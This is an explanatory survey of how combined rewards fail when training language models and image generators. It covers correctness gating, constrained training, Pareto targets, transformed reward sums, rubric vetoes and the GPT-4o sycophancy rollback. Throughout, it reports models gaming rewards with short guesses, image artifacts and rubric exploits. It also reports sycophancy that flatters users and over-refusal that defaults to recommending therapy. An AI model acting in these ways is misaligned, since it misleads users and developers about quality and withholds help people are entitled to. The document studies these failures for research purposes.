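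Gates that combine several requirements can also remove too much of the learning signal, because a model that often breaks at least one requirement learns little from a reward that is nearly always zero. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model on a score that drops to zero after any serious violation, such as a collision the model caused. The model scored 0.612 on real driving scenes, down from 0.651 before this training. Their Lagrangian method, which treated most of the same requirements as constraints, reached 0.774.

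### Choosing the anchor by how far training moves the model

Correctness is the obvious anchor in these experiments. For cases where the priority is less clear, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measuring how far each copy has moved, and choosing the reward that caused the least movement. Joint training then restarts from the original model.

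Their measure is the KL divergence per token, averaged over text that the trained model writes. The direction matters because text from the starting model may almost never contain the shortcut. If 5 percent of the trained model's output is a new kind of response and the rest is unchanged, the divergence measured on the starting model's text is at most −log(0.95), or about 0.05, however unusual the new responses are. The divergence can be much larger when measured on the trained model's text.

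Correctness caused the least divergence from the starting model in every reported setting. For Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 1.01 for correctness and 4.18 for brevity. When measured on the starting model's text, it was 0.68 for correctness and 0.15 for brevity, so selecting the component by that measure would have led to brevity instead.

Each trial run used about 7.5 percent as much data as a main run, measured as steps times batch size. The total is manageable with two rewards but becomes large with many.

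Li and colleagues acknowledge that little movement doesn't guarantee agreement with true quality. The method would select a reward that no response earns, because every group would have equal scores and the reward would cause no movement. It would also favor a reward that the starting model already satisfies, for the same reason. The procedure also assumes that at least one reward has no unusual shortcut. If a model finds a way to cheat the correctness check, gating will protect the cheating.

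The method allows only one primary reward, and Li and colleagues leave cases with several equally important goals to future work. Their proofs cover only two binary rewards, but they also tested a combination of three, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. Summing these rewards reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 1.8 percent. Gating kept it at 45.2 percent without raising the share of negative answers much above its level with the correctness reward alone.

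### Larger models and runs that did not collapse

The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response and a brevity bonus for responses under 512. Under the equal sum, its median response length fell from 586 tokens to 9 early in training. The length then recovered and fluctuated, and the model's final accuracy was 57.9 percent. Its final accuracy was 66.3 percent with gating and 70.8 percent with correctness alone.

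With the bonus for negative answers, the same model's accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 4.4 percent by the end. A developer who stopped the experiment before this drop would have concluded that the bonus was harmless at this scale.

Li and colleagues also trained Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on easier problems, about half of which the models could already solve. The bonus for negative answers still reduced accuracy to between about 6 and 12 percent for every method except gating. Gating matched or slightly exceeded the 77 percent accuracy achieved by rewarding correctness alone.

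The brevity bonus had more varied effects on Llama. Under several methods, the models guessed without reasoning and reached accuracies of only 26 to 29 percent. But models trained with the equal sum on the 8-billion-parameter model, Dr.GRPO on the smaller one and the lower-of-two rule on both learned to reason within the bonus's 128-token limit and kept accuracies of 55 to 62 percent. The Lagrangian baseline stayed above 60 percent on both models, while gating reached 65.7 percent on the smaller one and 62.7 percent on the larger. Gating's advantage is much less clear than on Qwen3, and every method that shortened responses also lowered accuracy.

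### What the Lagrangian baseline tests

Li and colleagues based their Lagrangian baseline on Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training. Its reward is c + νb, where the multiplier ν starts at 0.5. After each batch, it changes by this rule:

ν ← max{0, ν + 0.05(0.5 − B)}

B is the share of responses that earn the bonus. The rule therefore sets a floor of 50 percent, and ν can't go below zero.

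For Qwen3-1.7B with the brevity bonus, only 2.4 percent of responses were short before training, so the multiplier at first rose by about 0.024 per batch, which strengthened the incentive for brevity. If every response is short, the multiplier falls by 0.025 per batch and takes twenty batches to go from 0.5 to zero. Li and colleagues report that it reached zero within about twenty steps of the bonus rate passing 50 percent, after which training continued on correctness alone.

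The models nevertheless stayed collapsed. Qwen3-4B ended with a pass@4 of 0.222, almost the same as with the equal sum. Once every response in a group is a nine-token guess, rewarding correctness can only favor better guesses, because the model no longer samples longer reasoning. Removing a harmful bonus may therefore not undo its effects.

This is good evidence against a floor on an easy bonus. It is much weaker evidence about the constrained methods meant to prevent overoptimization, because the baseline has neither a ceiling nor an equality constraint at a measured proxy point. This is an interpretation of the formula, and Li and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Moskovitz and colleagues' best method used equality constraints, whose multipliers can become negative.

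The threshold is also a problem, because Li and colleagues set it to 0.5 for both maths bonuses rather than to a value beyond which they had found that accuracy falls. Only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative answer. If half of a model's answers are negative, at least about 45 percent of its answers must be wrong, so a model has to make errors to reach the floor for the negative-answer bonus. A ceiling of 5 percent would at least have been consistent with perfect accuracy.

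An equality constraint might still have failed. If 99.9 percent of responses were already short when the multiplier became negative, fewer than 1 percent of eight-response groups would contain a long response. In all the other groups, a penalty for brevity would have no effect under GRPO, so the penalty would have to start earlier. A model could also meet a 50 percent target by guessing on half of the problems and reasoning on the rest.

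A floor can work better when it applies to correctness. Girgis and colleagues made brevity the main reward on grade-school maths problems and set floors for correctness and two format requirements. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Correctness | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, rewards added before normalization | 73.1% | 120 |
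| Constrained GRPO, rewards normalized separately | 88.7% | 257 |
| Constrained PPO | 89.1% | 328 |

The correctness floor in this experiment pushes for more correct answers whenever correctness is too low, whereas the constraint in Li and colleagues' baseline pushed only for the bonus. Grade-school problems are also much easier than the ones Li and colleagues used, so the two experiments don't show how a correctness floor would perform when most groups contain no correct answer.

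### A component pushed too far or a faulty rule

One explanation for the collapse is that training pushed a useful component past its proxy point. Qwen3-4B's results with the brevity bonus fit this account. With correctness alone, 20 percent of its responses were short and its accuracy was 50 percent. With gating, 71 percent were short and accuracy fell only to 44 percent. With the equal sum, all were short and accuracy fell to 21 percent. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to find the level at which brevity starts to do real harm and hold training there.

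Li and colleagues favor a different explanation, that the problem lies in the rule for combining the rewards. Neither reward in the brevity experiment is wrong by itself, but their sum gives a short guess as much credit as a long, correct solution. The theorem doesn't involve a proxy point. On this account, the remedy is to change which combinations of rewards earn credit, as gating does.

The Llama runs favor the second explanation, at least for brevity. Under the symmetric methods, at least 93 percent of responses were short, yet accuracy ranged from 26 to 62 percent. Quality therefore depended on whether the short responses contained reasoning or guesses, rather than on the level of brevity, and a threshold on average brevity can't distinguish reasoning from guesses.

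For the bonus on negative answers, both explanations lead to much the same prediction. Only 5 percent of the problems have negative answers, so a model that gives them more often must lose accuracy, which makes 5 percent the obvious threshold. When the rewards are summed, a wrong negative answer also earns as much as a correct positive one, so gating the bonus on correctness removes the incentive to exceed that threshold.

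After gated training, 55 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were short, and its accuracy was 28 percent. As a direct test, Li and colleagues could train the same model with an equality constraint that holds the share of short responses at 55 percent, letting the multiplier become negative before all the responses become short. Similar accuracy would suggest that controlling this share is enough. If accuracy were much lower, the model would have met the target with guesses, and the combining rule would be the main problem.

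## Image generators trained on several preference scores

Image generation usually has no correct final answer that the other rewards can be made conditional on, so developers often add several imperfect scores together. This makes it useful for testing whether some components become misleading sooner than others, and whether adding components helps.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. To train it on a reward, developers score the finished image with a reward model, then either reinforce the steps that led to high scores or pass the score's gradient back through the reward model into the generator.

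### Strong and weak reward models

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four reward models. They classified ICT and HP as strong and CLIP and HPS as weak, based on how often each picked the better of two images.

| Reward model | What it scores | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on pairs judged by people |
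|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match between image and prompt | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| HPS | Predicted human preference | 72.9% | 67.0% |
| ICT | How fully the image contains what the prompt describes | 87.6% | 64.7% |
| HP | Visual appeal, without seeing the prompt | 88.5% | 65.0% |

The last column, which weakens the classification considerably, comes from *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced ICT and HP. One of the two datasets contained pairs of images that people had chosen between. The other added a third image, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from a more detailed prompt, and the researchers counted it as better than both. They trained ICT and HP to rank this third image highest, and on the test set both did so every time. On the pairs that people had judged, the four models were almost equally accurate,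 and HPS did best.

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) independently supports HPS's advantage over CLIP. On a benchmark of images from newer generators, it reports 65.3 percent for the second version of HPS and 48.6 percent for CLIP.

### Which scores failed first

Ba and colleagues first trained on all four scores, and GPT-4o inspected the images every 100 steps. At step 200 it found oversaturated colors and vertical stripes, so the system removed HPS and went back to step 100. At step 600 it found pixelated textures, so the system removed CLIP and went back to step 500. Training on ICT and HP then stayed stable up to step 800, when the method moved to its second phase.

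The more accurate of the two weak models therefore failed first, but the order may depend on the training setup. In Ba and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which used a learning rate one tenth as high, training on CLIP alone collapsed. The model's score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, counts, colors and positions, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Training on HPS alone left the score at 0.69.

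The 2026 paper describes breakdowns caused by all four models, including the two strong ones, ICT and HP, with ICT's the mildest. It also tracks the scores for one prompt through a run in which human experts blamed HPS for damage from step 200 onward. Between steps 100 and 500, the average HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224 and CLIP from 0.288 to 0.159. The two strong models' scores rose as quality fell, ICT's from 0.784 to 0.866 and HP's slightly. One prompt can't establish which component caused the damage, but it gives a reason to doubt that high accuracy makes a score safe to maximize.

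Yang and colleagues compared two reward models with nearly equal accuracy, HPSv3 and their own DiT-Reward, after training both on the same preference data. Images visibly degraded at a similar stage in both runs, around step 1020. HPSv3 tended to exaggerate saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward could produce muted colors and faces that didn't belong in the scene. Reward components can therefore cause different flaws even when overoptimization becomes visible at about the same time.

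### Why score ranges matter

The four scores vary by very different amounts. For one prompt at step 300, the standard deviation across 50 images was 0.09 for ICT and 0.0006 for HP. In an unscaled sum, an ordinary difference in ICT would outweigh any plausible difference in HP.

GRPO's normalization can cause the opposite problem, as it did with small bonus weights. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, so the normalization magnifies negligible differences. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) makes the same argument about CLIP and HPS.

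Ranges also differ between prompts, which is the problem that Ba and colleagues' method addresses. Suppose the best acceptable picture of a plain green triangle scores 0.6 and the best acceptable picture of a busy market scores 0.9. Earlier methods minimize

C − Σₖ wₖRₖ

where Rₖ is the score from reward model k, wₖ is its weight, and C is a constant meant to represent the highest possible total. Ba and colleagues argue that C is too high for some prompts, so training pushes their images past the best acceptable score.

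The value of C can't be the direct cause, because a constant has no effect on the gradient. The loss rewards a higher total at every level, so training keeps pushing the triangle's score up after it reaches 0.6, when only distortions can raise it further. Each prompt in effect has its own proxy point, which a threshold on the average over all prompts would miss.

### Targets from the Pareto front

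Before training, the method generates 50 images for each prompt and scores them. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto front. The example below uses two scores.

| Image | ICT | HP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.776 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.775 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.779 |
| New image | 0.85 | 0.774 |

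A, B and C form the front because each beats the others on one score and loses on the other. All three dominate the new image, so training moves its scores toward theirs. With several new images, optimal transport matches them to points on the front in the way that minimizes the total squared distance between scores, while giving every point on the front a share of the new images. That total distance is the training loss.

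As the paper describes this phase, the loss includes only images that every point on the front dominates. If the new image's ICT score rose to 0.89, C would no longer dominate it and the image would drop out of the loss, whereas a weighted sum would keep rewarding higher scores.

These targets are reachable because they are combinations of scores that the starting model has already produced. But they don't come from a separate measurement of quality, so if the highest-scoring of the 50 images are already distorted, the targets will favor distorted images.

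The second phase uses only ICT and HP and takes its targets from the better images in each new batch. Those targets rise as the model improves, so this phase has no fixed limit and could eventually overoptimize both scores.

### Results against weighted sums

Ba and colleagues compared each trained model's images with the starting model's. The table gives the percentage of images that scored better or worse on several rewards at once.

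| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 26.6 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Sum with more weight on HP and HPS | 28.3 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Separate target for each score | 28.3 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Pareto method | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

Training on HP alone produced more images that improved on all four scores than training on any of the four weighted sums tested, although the weighted sums produced fewer images that got worse on all four. Removing components also helped the Pareto method. In its first phase, letting GPT-4o drop failing rewards and restore earlier models raised the share of images that improved on all four scores from 7.4 to 14.9 percent, even though that measure still included the dropped rewards.

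The baseline with separate targets resembles the PPO-SAT method from the dialogue experiment because it minimizes the squared distance between each score and its own target. If each target is the highest value of that score on the front, the targets in the example would be 0.94 for ICT and 0.779 for HP, a combination that no image achieved. The Pareto method avoids such combinations by keeping each image's scores together.

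Ba and colleagues didn't train on a weighted sum of ICT and HP alone, so their comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the Pareto targets and how much from dropping CLIP and HPS.

The measures in the table reuse the training rewards. On three reward models that weren't used in training, the Pareto method also had the highest average scores, though by small margins. The human evaluation is more direct evidence. Ten annotators compared pairs of images for appeal and faithfulness to the prompt. They preferred the Pareto method's images to the starting model's in 76.3 percent of comparisons, to those from the sum with more weight on HP and HPS in 79.6 percent, and to those from separate targets in 68.8 percent. The closest result was against HP alone, where they preferred the Pareto method's images in 61.3 percent.

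The paper describes 300 prompts, but every win rate it reports equals a whole number of wins out of 93. With 93 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the lead over HP alone is much less certain than the lead over the weighted sum.

### Missing backgrounds

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared single-reward and multi-reward training more directly. It used a version of PPO that estimates value from the partly denoised image. One reward was GenEval, which in this training gave 1 if an image met all of the prompt's requirements for objects, counts and colors, and 0 otherwise.

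Models trained on GenEval alone often drew the right objects but omitted or simplified the background, because the reward didn't score backgrounds. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes a similar shortcut in models rewarded for accurate lettering, which filled more and more of the image with text until the rest of the scene collapsed.

When Liang and colleagues added HPS to GenEval, the models kept the required objects and produced richer scenes. Shortcuts appeared later and were milder than with GenEval alone. With long enough training, the shortcuts could still dominate, so the researchers recommend early stopping even with several rewards.

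They also tested a KL penalty, which slowed the rise in reward. But when runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their images showed similar shortcuts, so the penalty mainly changed how soon the shortcuts appeared. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

The researchers support both claims only with example images and their own descriptions. They report no human ratings and don't say at which step the shortcuts began. Their tables contain only the training rewards, shown here for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 300 iterations.

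| Reward | Before training | Trained alone | Trained with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| HPS | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |

Every score rose less when the model trained on all three. A shortcut could therefore appear later simply because training had optimized each component less.

### Restraint or delay

If the components restrain one another, HPS penalizes empty backgrounds, and the model has to find a better way to raise its GenEval score. If they only delay overoptimization, the model changes in the same way but more slowly, and still reaches the same turning point.

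To separate these explanations, researchers could save models throughout a GenEval run and a GenEval-plus-HPS run, have people rate their images, and plot quality against the GenEval score instead of the training step. If HPS only causes delay, the two curves should coincide. If it restrains the shortcut, quality should be higher at the same GenEval score and reach a higher peak. Both runs would have to continue well past their peaks.

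Liang and colleagues compared the KL runs at equal reward in this way, but they don't report the same comparison for multiple rewards. Yang and colleagues' evaluation schedule would suit such a comparison, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts every 60 steps. With DiT-Reward, the training reward was still rising after both judges' scores had peaked.

The best available evidence suggests that a reward component limits the faults it can detect. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro models on HPS, on an object detector's score, and on both. GPT-4o rated the realism of the images. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on HPS alone lowered the realism rating from 0.547 to 0.475, while training on both scores raised it to 0.570.

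Image generators trained on the combined rewards still produced duplicated limbs and distorted objects. Hong and colleagues tested the reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such faults. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance, and the detector scored both images equally in 143. As with ensembles, combining scores can't correct a fault that none of them detects.

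The researchers then added a reward designed to identify these faults, which picked the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs. Combined with HPS, it raised realism to 0.661. Adding the detector as a third reward gave 0.647, so the detector did not improve realism once the new reward was present. What the components measure seems to matter more than how many are used.

This also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which adding an attribute to the proxy protects that attribute but not those left out. HPS may therefore discourage empty backgrounds while training moves more slowly toward faults that no component detects. Hong and colleagues report final scores rather than realism throughout training, so their results don't show whether the new reward would eventually become misleading too.

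### What may not carry over to text

The timing of the failures probably won't transfer to language models. Ba and colleagues passed gradients from the reward models directly into the image generator, and these gradients specify exactly how to change an image to raise its score. Language models produce discrete tokens, so developers normally train them with reinforcement learning, which uses only the score. However, Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, which generates images as tokens, so shared blind spots aren't specific to diffusion.

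The failures may also be harder to detect in text, because a fluent but false answer has no visible artifacts. Each image reward produced recognizable artifacts, such as stripes or pixelation, and GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5 percent of 200 test cases.

The Pareto targets would need the most caution. If the two scores are correctness and brevity, a correct but long answer gets (1, 0) and a short, wrong guess gets (0, 1). Neither dominates the other, so the guess is on the Pareto front and becomes a target unless another sampled answer is both correct and short. The Pareto rule treats the two scores symmetrically, so a developer who cares more about correctness would still need to reward brevity only when the answer is correct.

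## Helpfulness, harmlessness and user approval in chat assistants

Most requests to a chat assistant have no single correct answer, so developers usually cannot make the other rewards depend on correctness. Since at least 2022, developers have reported that training pushed one goal too far at the expense of others. They usually noticed this by reading the assistant's answers and seldom measured where quality began to fall.

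### Refusal as the easy way to be harmless

In early work at Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with text-based tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers trained a single reward model on both sets of comparisons, so the reward was one learned score rather than a sum, but they could track it separately on the two kinds of prompt.

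Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of the models they trained gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, the models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness while underoptimizing helpfulness.

They based this on comparing the trained model's scores with those of the answers in the preference data. On harmlessness prompts, its scores had reached the upper tail of the data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On helpfulness prompts, its scores were still in the normal range. This check needs no new ratings, but it shows only that the model has moved beyond familiar answers, not at what point its answers got worse.

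Refusing was an easier way to get a high score than being helpful. To do very well on a prompt designed to provoke harm, a model probably only had to recognize the request as harmful and reply "I can't answer that". Being helpful is harder because each request takes different knowledge and skills.

Anthropic's data collection method made this worse. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful answer, so their conversations drifted toward harm, and the data contained little guidance on how to respond well after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but their data showed the model only what to avoid.

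They report that using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. This is similar to lowering the weight on harmlessness, so it slows the drift toward refusals but doesn't determine when to stop training. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response to harmful requests, which would make the harmlessness score itself a better measure.

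Bai and colleagues also see no good reason to use the reward model's raw score as the training reward. In a footnote, they suggest that penalizing bad answers more strongly might work better.

### Diminishing returns around a reference answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a reward with this property. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. If the two answers score r and r_ref, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of this as σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The new reward is the logarithm of that probability:

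u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. With a penalty of weight γ, ideal training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to exp(u/γ). If u is the log-probability that the answer is good, exp(u/γ) is that probability raised to the power 1/γ. With γ = 1, the trained model's answers therefore follow the same distribution as the starting model's good answers.

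Since log σ(x) = −log(1 + e⁻ˣ), the gain from each further two points of raw score is easy to calculate.

| Score relative to the reference | Transformed reward | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | – |
| −2 | −2.13 | 1.89 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 1.43 |
| +2 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
| +4 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

With the raw score, every step would gain 2. The slope of the transformed reward is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is the probability that a person would prefer the reference. It is close to 1 for poor answers, ½ at the reference, and close to 0 for answers far above it.

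Wang and colleagues consider two excellent answers, one preferred to the reference 99 percent of the time and the other 99.9 percent. With γ = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, so the larger shift would mostly amplify noise.

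The real runs used much weaker penalties, which widens the contrast. In the helpfulness runs with the weakest penalties, γ was about 0.09 for the raw score and 0.02 for the transformed score. At those values, the factors for an ideal optimizer would be more than 200 billion for the raw score and about 1.6 for the transformed score.

### Adding the transformed scores

When there are several reward models, Wang and colleagues transform each score into the log-probability that the answer is good on the property that model measures, then add the results. If people's judgments of the different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer, the sum is the log-probability that the answer is good in every respect, because adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities.

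Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 percent of the time on helpfulness and 90 percent on harmlessness, while another beats it 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. Each answer's raw scores add up to about 4.4 points above the reference, so a plain sum treats the two answers as equal. The products of the two win rates are 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second, so the transformed sum favors the first, more balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

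The transformation also limits how far one component can make up for another. If an answer is at the reference on both properties, making it more harmless can add at most 0.69 to the total, which offsets a fall in helpfulness of at most 1.1 points. In a raw sum, a high enough harmlessness score could offset any loss of helpfulness, so an assistant that refuses too much can still earn a high reward.

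This protection requires scores that vary by degree. If two rewards are yes-or-no and share a reference, the transformation only rescales their plain sum, and GRPO's normalization cancels the rescaling.

### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public data, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each on half of the training data, and used the other half for PPO training of a small PaLM 2 model. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and they repeated the runs with different KL penalties.

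For harmlessness alone, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, it was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt. When they combined the rewards in PPO, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. They tried nine weights on helpfulness, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the best, 0.6.

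A larger T5 model scored the answers, and an answer won if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum at every KL divergence, and the gap was largest at high divergence, where the raw sum's win rate fell. Wang and colleagues show the win rates only as curves. They also found that the transformed sum did better in best-of-n sampling, with n up to 191.

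The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such a judge detected less overoptimization than a PaLM 2 judge, so the decline under the raw sum may have been worse than it looked. Wang and colleagues also used PaLM 2 to judge the single-reward experiments, where the transformed reward again did better at every divergence, but they ran no comparable check on the combined experiment.

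Training on transformed scores also made two known shortcuts much less common. Models trained on raw helpfulness scores overused lists, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to see a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other professional, as Anthropic's had done.

Under the raw weighted sum, the model reached very high harmlessness scores even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. According to Wang and colleagues, it then exploited the helpfulness reward model more than a model trained on helpfulness alone did, to keep its helpfulness score up. Adding a component to a composite reward can therefore increase overoptimization of the component it was supposed to balance.

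The reference was essential. Subtracting it without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change which one scores highest. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt made results worse than the baseline. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a fixed reference may be far too low for some prompts and far too high for others.

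### A reference answer compared with a measured threshold

The reference serves some of the same purpose as a proxy point but is based on different information. Moskovitz and colleagues set their thresholds by measuring the quality of trained models. Wang and colleagues set theirs from a stock refusal or from the reward model's scores for the starting model's answers. This takes much less work, and when they compare the two methods, they mention that theirs avoids the quality measurements. But if the reward model overrates lists, the 85th-percentile score may come from answers full of lists.

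Unlike an equality constraint, the transformed reward never penalizes a high score. It only makes further gains less valuable, so the KL penalty or the other components must stop the score from rising. If answers get worse beyond 300 words, a saturating reward for length still slightly favors 400 words over 300.

The soft limit is also more precise than a threshold on an average, because it applies to each answer separately and the reference can vary by prompt. A model can't make up for many poor answers with a few outstanding ones, because gains above the reference count for little. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the trained models, which had fewer very low and very high scores.

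Developers still have to choose the references, which also act as weights. Lowering the reference for one component makes it saturate sooner, so training concentrates on the others. Wang and colleagues chose the 75th percentile for helpfulness partly because the best sum of raw rewards gave helpfulness more weight, and say their choices are probably not optimal. They describe constrained training as complementary to their method, so a developer could in principle measure proxy points and use them as references.

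### Saturation and vetoes in checklist rewards

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) later applied saturation to rubric scores in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with more than 10,000 rubrics, each of which produces several scores. They combined the scores using saturation functions rather than a plain weighted sum. These functions give diminishing credit for a criterion beyond a certain level, so the model gains more by improving its weaker areas.

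They combine this with vetoes, under which failing one critical criterion cancels the reward from all the others. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, so the researchers examined answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the exploits into types and wrote a rubric against them that acts as a veto. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and let them train for longer.

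The trained model's average over seven writing, emotional-intelligence and instruction-following benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, although one instruction-following score fell from 83.6 to 81.7. These gains come from the whole system, including the rubrics, the choice of data and a two-stage training schedule, so they don't show how much saturation contributed.

Saturation can't help with a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model while judges without one preferred the original, even when the judges were strong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such a case from Mahmoud and colleagues, in which the rubric-based judge preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts and judges without the rubric preferred the original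 on 78.4 percent.

About 90 percent of that rubric's weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular medical fact. After training, answers met 42.5 percent of these criteria, up from 27.6 percent. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The survey also warns that a model can satisfy a criterion about consulting a healthcare provider by adding a stock disclaimer, much as Anthropic's early models recommended therapy.

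*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests several explanations for a similar decline in the appropriateness of answers in medical consultations. Making the answers 42 percent shorter did not make them more appropriate, so length alone wasn't the cause. A judge from another model family ranked the models in the same order. Raising the KL penalty restored appropriateness only at levels that stopped the model from learning.

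Changing how the criteria combine worked better. When the researchers kept the wording but gave credit only if all the criteria in a group were met, the model recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 percent. Wang and colleagues' sum also favors meeting several criteria together, but less strictly than requiring all of them. Each change left more than 60 percent of the loss, so the plain sum was probably only part of the problem.

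### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known incident involving user approval followed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

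OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on rewards from several sources, and that the choice and weighting of these rewards shape the result. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

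OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. A few days earlier, its shorter statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

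Several of OpenAI's tests did not detect the update's sycophancy. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

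Another weakness of the user trial was that it probably relied in part on the same kind of signal that training had just started to reward, since OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI says only that the trial lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail.

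OpenAI doesn't say that user approval passed its proxy point. That is plausible, since the company describes the thumbs signal as often useful and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the signal may instead have favored agreeable answers at every level, with the primary reward too weak to offset it. Limiting the approval score would suit the first explanation, while restoring the primary reward's influence would suit the second.

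OpenAI published neither the weights nor any measurements of quality at different approval scores. The rollback doesn't identify the cause either, because it reversed all the changes at once. Retraining with the other changes but without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal mattered. OpenAI could also look for a turning point by rating saved models from the original run and plotting their quality against the approval score.

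In the shorter statement, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The remedies in the fuller account mostly concern testing. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

### What a reward for user approval costs

Meta published a more controlled test of the same kind of reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, weighting the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3 in all three, and the predicted Love reactions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set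 of prompts.

In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and 28 percent with the larger one. These reactions are rare, at about one per thousand messages, so a 28 percent increase from that rate would bring them to about 1.3 per thousand.

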